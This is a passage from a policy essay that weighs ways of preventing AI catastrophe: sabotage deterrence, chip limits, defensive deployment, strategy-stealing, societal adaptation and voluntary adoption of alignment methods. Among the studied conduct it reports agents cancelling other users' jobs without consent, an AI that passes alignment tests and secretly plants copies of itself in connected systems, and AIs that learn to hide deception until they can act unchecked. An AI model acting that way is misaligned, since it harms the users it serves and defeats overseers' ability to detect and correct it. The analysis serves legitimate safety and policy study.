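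Sabotage deters only if states can recognise which project to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to see. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, partly because better algorithms had let the company build it cheaply. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for an intelligence service to understand it in time, and the service would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone.

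Arnold describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI development. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had won. Because missing a real race would be much worse, a frightened government might strike on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, might strike first.

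The red line is also vague. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that AI takes over research work gradually, so a state could approach a full recursion in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* similarly lists unclear red lines and limited visibility among the ways AI differs from nuclear weapons.

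Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposals. They note that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, so states would have time to act, and that states could agree on an earlier line if acting then proved too late. They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has brought down the power grid with one.

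The power-grid example supports their case less than they suggest. A blackout is obvious to everyone, so even a vague threat can be tied to it, but nobody outside a laboratory can see when its AIs stop needing human colleagues. The point about races in general is stronger, because governments will make these mistakes without MAIM too, perhaps while communicating less with each other.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined rival. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to an earlier copy if somebody corrupts the model. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the work. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, argue that a state loses the same thing whether it gives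 up its project or has it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack is expensive and slows it down, and that a rival that pressed on anyway would reveal its intentions.

MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips and the data centres that collect them in large numbers, because inspectors can find those more easily than they can judge how independent an AI researcher has become. The draft treaty, published seven months later, follows this approach. Scher and colleagues say that clusters of 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

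### When a forbidden model needs less hardware

Setting a limit early helps only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. That decline is about twice as fast as in the OpenAI estimate that Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed.

If the rate continued after the treaty took effect, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 H100s could train it in nine days. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the limit on unsupervised clusters from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. They would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

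For this reason they also want to ban research that makes AI training more efficient. If such a ban reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.3-fold, the chip limits would give nearly seventeen years of protection instead of four. But progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. A completely different approach to AI might need far less hardware and make the chip limits irrelevant.

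In the long run, the halt therefore depends on the ban on research, which is harder to check than the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues think checking it is manageable because, by their count, the leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Officials could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. But millions of people know the basics of AI, and if a few of them looked for a new approach on ordinary computers, they would be very hard to find.

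Better algorithms also weaken MAIM, because they make smaller projects possible, which offer fewer targets for sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI systems to help with inspections by the time development needs much less computing power. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late.

### Whether AI has a bottleneck like enriched uranium

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, think restriction is the wrong main defence. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They write that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, constant inspection and sometimes military force, and was enforceable only because enriched uranium is hard to get, an obstacle Yudkowsky had also pointed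 to. They see no comparable obstacle in AI, because the main techniques are common knowledge and, they believe, hostile states can match the best models within months. They consider American export controls on chips modest and defensible, but think openly available models keep the public at most a few months behind the frontier anyway.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that nonproliferation would require governments to take on more and more power. To enforce it, governments would have to control who may use powerful models, which models companies may release and perhaps where AI researchers may travel. They would need more of these powers as models improved, and more again when the next dangerous technology appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the American attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations undid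 most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The two also warn that a defence with a single chokepoint is brittle, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could break it.

Scher and colleagues had already argued that chips are a bottleneck. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think other countries could still monitor production and that it would be hard to hide a copy of the whole industry from them.

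This is a good answer about hardware, though it does not cover algorithms. The two sides also have different policies in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a world where leading companies keep building better models while governments try to keep others from getting them, so followers who are a few months behind will match each new model a few months later. MIRI wants to stop the leaders too, so that there is no new model to catch up with. A follower that had reached the old frontier would need a large, visible cluster to go beyond it, at least until algorithms improved. Kapoor and Narayanan are also writing about misuse, where an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the job. They do not consider a superintelligence that escapes control, a danger that might justify much greater sacrifices to achieve a halt.

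The draft treaty supports much of their prediction about the growth of government power. It already includes research bans and monitoring of researchers' jobs, and officials could lower the limits or extend the bans to other kinds of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that without a halt, between one and ten people at a private company might control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. They also point out that democracies already station inspectors in nuclear plants and restrict what people may publish about nuclear weapons.

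How much a restriction helps depends on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They do not want to rely on a short pause in which AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy. They would rather prepare for a long halt that governments could end early. Five years might also give other developers enough time to test and adopt a method that one developer had found, but a few months probably would not.

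Hendrycks and Khoja want deterrence to hold only for some years, until states can check on each other well enough to make firmer agreements. Kapoor and Narayanan expect to gain only months, which they would use to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other likely targets before dangerous capabilities become widely available.

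## The view that safe AIs and a prepared society can withstand an unsafe one

Strengthening hospitals and power grids makes most sense if some dangerous AI is likely to get past every restriction. People who put defence first accept that one will, but they think the world could survive it because many safe AIs would already exist and society can prepare for a danger it sees coming.

The defences would have to be very good, though. In the ten-developer example, stopping 90% of failures still left a 16.7% chance of catastrophe. Stopping 95% would reduce it to 8.7%, and stopping 99% to 1.8%. Those figures cover only one period. If the developers took the same risks for five periods and the defences still stopped only 90% of failures, the chance would be about 60%.

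### Copying an unaligned AI's strategy

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known theoretical argument for this view. It assumes that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-term future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence, which they can decide later how to use.

The name comes from a proof in game theory. In some games, an extra move can never hurt a player. The second player in such a game cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then follow the same strategy, and both players cannot win.

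Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AIs. If the unaligned AIs find a clever way to make money, each group can have its own AI do the same. Every group should then end up with about as much influence as the unaligned AIs, leaving them with about 1% of the total. Christiano took this argument from Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher.

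The argument is much more reassuring if most developers have aligned AIs than if only a few do. If one developer in ten had an aligned AI and the other nine had unaligned AIs with equal resources, then by the same reasoning people would have about a tenth of the influence. A developer that solves alignment alone therefore needs either its AI to be very widely used or other developers to adopt its method.

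Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be too hard, so that people cannot get as much out of their AIs as an unaligned AI can achieve for itself. Humans are also fragile in ways an AI is not. For example, an unaligned AI could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. An AI might talk people out of their values, while nothing they said would change its goal. Many people also care mostly about the near future, so they may spend resources that an AI would save and invest. Christiano thinks this might give unaligned AIs a one-time advantage without changing the basic argument.

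In the discussion below the essay, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Even if researchers understood alignment, plenty of people might not bother with it. This exception matters most here because it describes the nine other developers and their customers. Human fragility is the next most important, because it could let an AI with very few resources do enormous damage. Impatience matters less, because people would lose influence gradually and have time to notice.

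Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, pointed out in the same discussion that copying an AI's strategy is a good plan only if it is feasible and the influence people gain gets them most of what they want. The second condition might not hold if speed is decisive. If either condition fails, Dai thought it would make more sense to seek enough of an advantage to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or to get governments to prevent them. Defence is supposed to make both responses unnecessary.

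Dai also saw a conflict between safety and competitiveness, because an AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, which unaligned AIs can exploit. Christiano replied that the AI should pursue what its user would want after reflection, which could include gathering resources whose value the user does not yet understand. Dai thought Christiano interpreted the user's wishes narrowly when arguing that the AI was safe and much more broadly when arguing that it could compete.

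If Dai is right, a developer might solve alignment for AIs that carry out limited tasks and still lack an AI that people could trust to compete on their behalf. Whether safe AIs and a prepared society can withstand an unsafe one therefore depends on what kind of alignment the developer has solved, as well as on how many people use it.

### Deploying safe AI and using the time before danger spreads

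Karnofsky describes a practical version of the same idea, "defensive deployment", in which a cautious developer holds an AI back until it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, then releases it urgently. If companies everywhere use safe AIs to find and repair security holes, an unsafe AI will have fewer to exploit. Competition from safe AIs will also make it harder for the unsafe AI to make money or gain allies. Both effects require the safe AIs to be about as capable as the unsafe one and already in wide use.

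In principle, a developer should release its AI when holding it back is more dangerous than releasing it. Karnofsky warns that this will be hard to judge, and that developers will be biased towards thinking their own systems are safer than everyone else's. In the ten-developer example, an incautious developer could use this reasoning to justify releasing an AI that the others should be defending against.

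Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, is more concerned with preparing society for misuse. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she accepts that AI may make it much easier for terrorists to attack infrastructure or release new biological weapons, and that a single attack could kill millions of people. But she doubts that governments could keep these abilities from terrorists indefinitely.

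Toner's reason is that training costs are falling, which also threatens MIRI's chip limits. A government can watch the most advanced projects by monitoring a few enormous computing clusters, but training an AI that can help make smallpox will take less hardware every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until governments had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

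Toner proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between the best models gaining a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Governments could use it to help operators of power and water systems improve their security, and companies could build defensive software with the newest models before attackers have equally good ones. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, and stockpile protective equipment. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in either field.

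Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available models, so that the ability spreads later, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier. Toner values trials that measure how much an AI helps people make biological weapons, because they can give warning before the ability is common. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known pathogens.

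The buffer may still be too short. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats might arrive at once. Toner is pessimistic about the world's chances if AI progress brings new weapons, economic upheaval and possible loss of control within a few years.

She also says that her argument does not cover AI takeover. Societies have long experience of adapting to bad people using dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than humans, and she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work there. A buffer might still help with loss of control if the developer that solved alignment was well ahead of the others. Its aligned AI would then be the first with the ability to take over, and everyone could prepare until the next developer caught up. If a careless developer reached that capability first,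 there might be no buffer.

### Adapting to one threat

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a method for finding defences against a particular threat. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability without changing whether the ability exists or who can get it. They trace the harm through five stages, and adaptation concerns the last three. Someone develops the ability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, this causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage.

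One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. Governments can try to avoid the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute cyberterrorists across borders, and by getting better at spotting intruders before they act. If the group attacks anyway, defenders can use AI to find and repair the weaknesses it would exploit, and operators can share warnings. If the power still goes out, hospitals with backup generators can keep working, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid can restore it sooner. Compensation can spread the cost. None of these measures requires knowing which developer's model the terrorists used.

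Bernardi and colleagues also apply the method to loss of control, which they picture as gradual. Companies, governments and armies come to rely on AI decision-makers because these seem more efficient, until people can no longer oversee important decisions. The proposed responses include limits on automation, human approval for high-stakes decisions, and government powers to remove a harmful AI from its post. These could work while people can still overrule the AIs, but they would do much less against a hostile AI that escaped from a careless company and attacked without ever being given a decision-making role. The paper also proposes making AIs act as people wish even when nobody can supervise them, which amounts to solving alignment.

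Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they help as AI changes. Britain's road-safety record shows that societies can do this, but it can take a long time. Decades passed between wide understanding of the harm from smoking and effective measures against it. Some damage from AI might be permanent before anyone had time to respond.

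Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want resilience to become central to how society manages AI risks. They treat alignment as one defence among many and consider resilience the most neglected. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that do not depend on aligning every model or keeping models out of the wrong hands. They also think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than the speed of technical progress will.

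That last claim is not very reassuring for defence, because slow institutions may delay some harmful uses of AI but also delay the repairs. An attacker can break into a hospital's computers even if the hospital has not adopted AI, while the hospital needs money, staff and perhaps new equipment to keep the attacker out. Kapoor and colleagues also report that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones. Whether a break-in has succeeded is often easy to check, whereas reforming a health service is very open-ended. This is a reason to start building resilience early, but it also suggests that safe AIs may help attackers' targets less than they help attackers.

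### When striking first pays

Defence might fail even if every AI obeyed its owner. Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, expects the first AGIs to follow orders, partly because the people running AI projects like power and partly because obedience looks easier to build than good values. Unless somebody stops the technology from spreading, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. One of them could order it to hide, build factories underground or far from Earth, make itself more intelligent and attack when ready.

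Herd thinks whoever attacks first will probably win. This puts AI owners in a prisoner's dilemma, where each has a reason to attack. They play it only once, because the losers may not survive to retaliate, and the number of players keeps growing. One vicious or frightened owner is enough to start an attack. Strategy-stealing offers little help, since a plan that stays hidden until it succeeds can't be copied in time.

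Herd considers several replies. AGIs could improve network security, but an AGI that secretly builds its own factories could bypass the networks. A coalition of AGIs could watch everyone for signs of an attack, though this might end privacy unless some form of encryption could protect it. The world has so far survived a nuclear standoff, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

After two days of discussion, Herd conceded that the world could survive for a time with a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, but indefinitely only if the AIs found ways to cooperate that no human has thought of. The risk grows with the number of owners. If, for illustration, each owner had an independent 1% chance of attacking in any year, the chance of an attack with five owners would be 4.9% in the first year and 39.5% over ten years. With a hundred owners, it would be 63.4% in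 the first year. Herd now expects the first owners of AGI to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, but hopes they will instead declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible and share the benefits.

The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether an AGI's owner could prepare a decisive attack unnoticed. Herd cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, who concludes that a pre-emptive act becomes necessary if AI-era weapons favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if someone can develop them cheaply or quietly. Attacking first would be much less attractive if a large attack needed factories that others could see, or if the victims could survive it and strike back. Herd describes many ways an AGI might attack but gives no evidence that it could prepare an attack secretly while other AGIs were looking for signs of it. That is a large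 gap in the argument, though defenders cannot show that their AGIs would find a hidden factory either.

### What the law allows a defender to do

A safe AI may also be unable to act against an unsafe one because its owners have to obey the law. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) compare five legal forms a defensive AI might take.

| Legal form | What the AI could do | Main limits |
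|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Few powers outside its clients' own servers |
| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Must wait for a crime and stay on its own territory |
| Army | Act in a hostile country | Risks war, and normally cannot act against its own citizens |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Risks escalation if anyone discovers it |
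| Sovereign | Use any power the constitution gives the state | May need a democratic mandate, which voters might refuse |

A dangerous AI has no such limits. It can steal money, break into data centres and copy itself onto other people's computers. It might also gain a lot of power legally, for instance by persuading people, and a police AI would then have no crime to act on until it was too late.

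Whether defenders can stop an unsafe AI also depends on its owners. Barten and Martin imagine an AI that runs a logistics network, passes its alignment tests and then secretly plants copies of itself in connected systems. Security software detects unusual traffic, independent monitors detect unusual use of computing power, and operators cut the AI off before it can do more. This defence works because the owners want to stop their own AI. If they thought it harmless or wanted it to take over, the defenders would need legal power to intervene, which they might not have in the country where the AI was running.

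Barten and Martin recommend many overlapping defences, so that one catches what another misses. If three safeguards each miss a fifth of attacks and fail independently, all three miss only 0.8%. But they add that if an attacker can take over by winning in just one field, such as biological weapons or hacking, successful defence in the others will not prevent the takeover. If there are six such fields and the defence has an independent 95% chance of holding in each, the chance that it holds in all six is only 73.5%.

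The law does give defenders some advantages, including money they can spend openly, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. They can repair software and develop vaccines without touching the attacker's computers. Governments could also give defensive AIs wider powers, although Barten and Martin warn that these might themselves threaten citizens. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage, and that humanity might face an existential threat even after solving the technical problem of alignment. Their legal objection is strongest against private defenders acting alone and much weaker against a government that has already prepared the necessary laws, at least within its own borders.

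### When every user has a separate agent

These defences all assume that many AIs serving different people can work together well enough. An experiment from October 2026 gives some reason to doubt this. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested up to five leading models in 77 scenarios where several users had to share something scarce. Researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers tried to get code accepted before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups of friends or travellers arranged meals and trips.

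In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. In some teams, the agents could message each other. The table shows how those teams did with two Claude models. The first two rows give the share of the best possible result, and the clinic row gives the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the displaced patient got a new one.

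| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth task, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did. Agents often placed a group's order before reading their waiting messages.

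In the computing task, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while the Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, but the score measured the value of everyone's completed work, so this doesn't show that Herd's first striker would benefit.

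These problems were often easy to fix, though the right fix varied from task to task. When Paliskara and colleagues told clinic agents to insist on same-day appointments, act on information from relatives and book before ending a call, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, better than the single agent. In the computing task, teams of four and eight beat the single agent when they had a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first, but teams of sixteen did not. For group orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages also helped.

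The experiment bears only indirectly on an unsafe AI, because the agents were doing simulated everyday tasks, some medically urgent, and none was told to harm anyone. It does show that a group of agents can do badly even when each is trying to help its own user. The fixes required someone with authority over the whole group to appoint a lead, issue common instructions or change their shared software. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such person where people's agents meet by chance. In the ten-developer example, the safe AIs would belong to competing companies, perhaps in countries that distrust each other, and someone would have to arrange common rules for them before the unsafe one appeared.

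## The view that a working method would spread without being forced

A more hopeful view is that once one developer finds a method that works, the others will adopt it without being forced, because it serves their own interests. By contrast, somebody has to impose common rules on competing companies' AIs, and somebody has to carry out chip inspections or sabotage. In the ten-developer example, each adopter would cut its own risk from 20% to 1%, and nobody would have to close a project or fight an unsafe AI.

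### From unsaleable AI to a shared method

According to this view, nobody wants an AI that disobeys its owner, not even a reckless company or a dictator. Customers will not buy an unreliable AI or trust it with important work. So as AI becomes more capable, alignment becomes the main limit on what a developer can deploy, and a solution becomes worth a lot of money. The method then spreads because researchers publish papers and change jobs, and competitors copy whatever seems to work. Once one company sells an AI that is both safe and competitive, the others can no longer claim that safety is impossible or too expensive.

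Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for the deployment part of this view in *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023). He argued that wanting to beat China to AGI, or just to build exciting products, was reason enough to invest in alignment. He asked whether anyone would be allowed to deploy an AI widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and compared this to seeking US approval for a drug with that risk.

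Aschenbrenner expected society to react to AGI much as it had to covid. In February 2020 he despaired that hardly anyone was paying attention, and within weeks the United States had locked down. He thought the reaction to AI would be clumsy and might fail altogether, but would probably be strong enough to delay any system whose makers had no convincing alignment solution. Such a solution would be extremely valuable to developers even if the reaction were a big barrier in only half of possible futures.

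He also gave a reason that does not depend on fear of extinction. A company cannot use an AI throughout the economy if it cannot stop the AI from breaking the law. Like Leike, he expected people to lose the ability to check an AI's work, for example when it proposes 100,000 lines of code.

Most of the pressure in this account comes from governments, journalists, company boards and employees. Buyers play a smaller part, as a reader defending Aschenbrenner pointed out. So even this argument needs some force, though only the ordinary kind that institutions already use on drugs and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on less force in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, partly because they expect its largest effects to take decades. If they are right, there may be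 no single difficult method that has to spread.

### Five conditions

For a method to protect the world by spreading voluntarily, people must know that it works, other developers must be able to copy it, it must be cheap, every capable developer must want it, and it must arrive in time. If each condition had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold only 33% of the time. The conditions are not really independent, since a frightening accident could make both developers more eager to adopt the method and regulators quicker to act, but the argument still depends on all five holding.

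**People would need to know that the method works.** A developer might have a sound method and be unable to prove it. Aschenbrenner wanted a solution clear enough for experts to agree on, because he doubted that the public would accept "probably not" as an answer to whether an AI would go haywire. In an online debate about whether one AGI project would be safer than several, a sceptic guessed that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check a technical argument that some AIs were aligned and others were not. The other side replied that the public often defers to a few experts or to a government agency.

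Those experts would still need to see the evidence, and producing it costs money. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes how a laboratory that discloses its work and lets others try to refute it bears the full cost and gains nothing unless its competitors do the same. Customers could change that by requiring disclosure in their contracts. It would be worse if experts agreed on a method that does not work, because developers would adopt it with confidence and stop looking for a better one.

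**Others can copy it.** In his last footnote, Aschenbrenner asks whether companies will keep alignment methods secret if those methods become valuable. This is a difficulty for the argument, because the demand that rewards a company for finding a solution also rewards it for hiding the solution. In the debate about AGI projects, the defender of having several projects suggested that a company might gain an economic advantage by proving its AI aligned in a way that others could not replicate. The company would lose that advantage as soon as the method spread.

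Secrets leak when people change jobs, but a competitor may not be able to use what it learns. If the leader relies on its own trusted AIs to supervise new ones, as Karnofsky expects, a written description of its method would be little help to a company without such AIs. Some methods might also help people build more powerful systems, which would give a careful developer a good reason not to publish them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading laboratories work together on safety research. This would avoid the problem of commercial secrecy, but only if the companies agreed.

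On this view, developers would adopt a working method because it would take little extra work and barely reduce their models' abilities. Researchers call these burdens the "safety tax". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a low-tax method that adds artificially written material to the text a model learns from in its first stage of training. The method requires no new algorithm and only marginally affects the model's general abilities. Some safety work could even bring benefits that make up for the extra work. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* gives the example of interpretability tools, which let engineers see what is happening inside a model and help them find ordinary faults as well as deception.

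The cheapest alignment methods may not be the ones the world needs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares how different alignment techniques could fail. Many share the same weaknesses, so using several together might add less protection than it seems to. Costlier proposals, such as Scientist AI, a design meant to explain the world without pursuing goals, avoid the weaknesses common to the easy techniques. According to the paper, private companies are unlikely to pay for such proposals because they fear falling behind.

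A capable developer may want an obedient AI but not a working alignment method, because it believes its AI is already obedient or cannot spare the time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their attitude to risk alone did not explain this. The experiment was a game, but it suggests that the developers who most need the method may be the least willing to stop to adopt it.

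*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with an economic model in which laboratories compete for a prize but share the danger. Removing the contest for the prize, before changing anything else, closed more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinated laboratories. Adding laboratories raised the total risk in the cases the researchers worked out. Racing laboratories also slowed to the coordinated pace if they all published their capabilities findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. Publishing only an alignment method would leave them competing for the prize.

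The method would also have to spread to every developer, because a single holdout among the ten still leaves a 26.9% chance of catastrophe. Misuse remains a risk even if all ten adopt it.

The method would have to spread in time, because late adoption is as dangerous as a late shutdown. If the nine other developers in the ten-developer example adopt it only halfway through the period, there is a 63% chance that one of them has already caused a catastrophe.

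In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that safety and business had until recently been "100% in alignment", because the businesses that bring in most of Anthropic's revenue dislike risk. But models now improve so quickly, she said, that the company sometimes needs longer to understand the dangers than its customers want to wait. Anthropic held back one class of models so that people could first fix security holes the models might exploit. A company with less patience or less money might not have waited.

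Aschenbrenner later put more weight on how long a lead a country has. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that a country two months ahead of its rival would have no margin for safety, while one two years ahead could spend part of its lead on alignment. He wanted the United States to use such a lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. So by then he was not counting on China to adopt a good method unprompted, although his earlier essay gives any government a reason to want one.

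### Safe enough to sell

The main objection comes from Karnofsky, who argues that making an AI safe enough to sell may take much less work, and different work, than making it robustly safe. If a developer catches its AI lying to customers and penalises the lies in training, the AI may become honest, or it may learn which lies people notice, keep its old aims and act on them only when nobody can stop it. Both versions would give customers truthful answers and pass the developer's tests.

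Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after the king who learned how his daughters would treat him only after he had given them his kingdom. How someone behaves without power over you is poor evidence of how they will behave with it. To distinguish a safe AI from one that behaves well only until it gains power, developers might have to examine the AI's inner workings for signs of its aims, or have AIs check one another while making it hard for them to conspire. A company can have a large safety team and an active ethics board without doing any of this, because it can make a pleasant and reliable product either way.

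Buyers pay for the safety they can see. Akash, commenting on Aschenbrenner's essay, feared that a company that solved only the problems it had to solve to make a sale would probably fool itself into thinking its systems were safe. He thought the more speculative problems that the market ignores should get extra attention.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents an economic model in which several firms build products on one provider's AI and pay when it causes accidents, such as a travel company's chatbot giving bad legal advice. A firm's cost for each unit it produces is *a* + *b*/*n*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI, *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* sets how costly accidents are, and β sets how fast more data reduces that cost. If β is ½, quadrupling the data halves the accident cost. Competition generally makes the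 firms invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits, but the provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full benefit of its own safety work.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, and the formula shows why they are different. An AI with a hidden aim causes no accidents until it acts on that aim. More training on accidents may not remove the aim, and the firms would save nothing by looking for it.

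A partly successful method can make things worse. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to be good for society. Suppose an AI would bring its developer a gain of 5 and society a gain of 20, while a catastrophe would cause society a loss of 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50. The developer gains on average if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 2%. At a risk of 20%, the developer does not release the AI. If a new method cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and society can expect to lose 30. A method that cut the risk to 1% would be good for both. A competitor that copies only the cheaper half of a good method could therefore do more harm than one that copies nothing.

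### Whether failures would create the demand

People who expect the method to spread can reply that buyers will learn things from failures that they can't learn from tests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent said developers would want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, because of the public and regulatory backlash. Aschenbrenner also expected scares that would get worse as AI improved. Even customers whose own AI had never caused trouble might want a more trustworthy one if researchers often caught AIs carrying out well-planned schemes in the laboratory.

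This reply assumes that a small failure comes before a large one. An AI that waits until it can win gives no warning. But it would have to judge correctly when it can win, and some AIs would probably act too soon, especially with ten developers releasing different models. The swarm in the Hugging Face incident showed itself early, but it was not hiding.

People must also be able to connect the harm to its cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Even a visible fault may not drive users away. The sceptic in the debate about AGI projects had switched to a more capable model that sometimes lied blatantly, and had seen many others switch too. But OpenAI did withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much.

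The most doubtful assumption is that developers would respond to a failure by adopting the robust method. Penalising the behaviour that caused the scandal would be cheaper, but it may only teach an AI to hide that behaviour. Complaints would stop and sales would recover, so people could believe that the market had solved the problem even if it had not.

Outsiders could push developers toward better alignment if they could tell which systems had it. In an experiment in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), participants chose whether to rely on AI systems whose quality they could not see. They used AI too much when bad systems were common and too little when bad systems were rare. Even partial disclosure steered people away from the bad systems and made their choices considerably better. But those systems were bad only in the sense that they performed their tasks poorly, which a test can measure.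 For robust alignment, someone would first have to invent a test that a misaligned AI cannot learn to pass while keeping its aims, and then stop developers from training their models against it.

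## How safety training spread between developers from 2022 to 2026

Developers have copied one another's safety training since 2022, and their papers show when much of the copying happened. This history partly tests whether good methods spread without being required. Most large developers adopted the methods that also improved their products, usually within about two years. Safeguards that mainly cost money or put off customers have spread much less, and by 2026 several leading companies had weakened theirs.

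### Learning from human feedback

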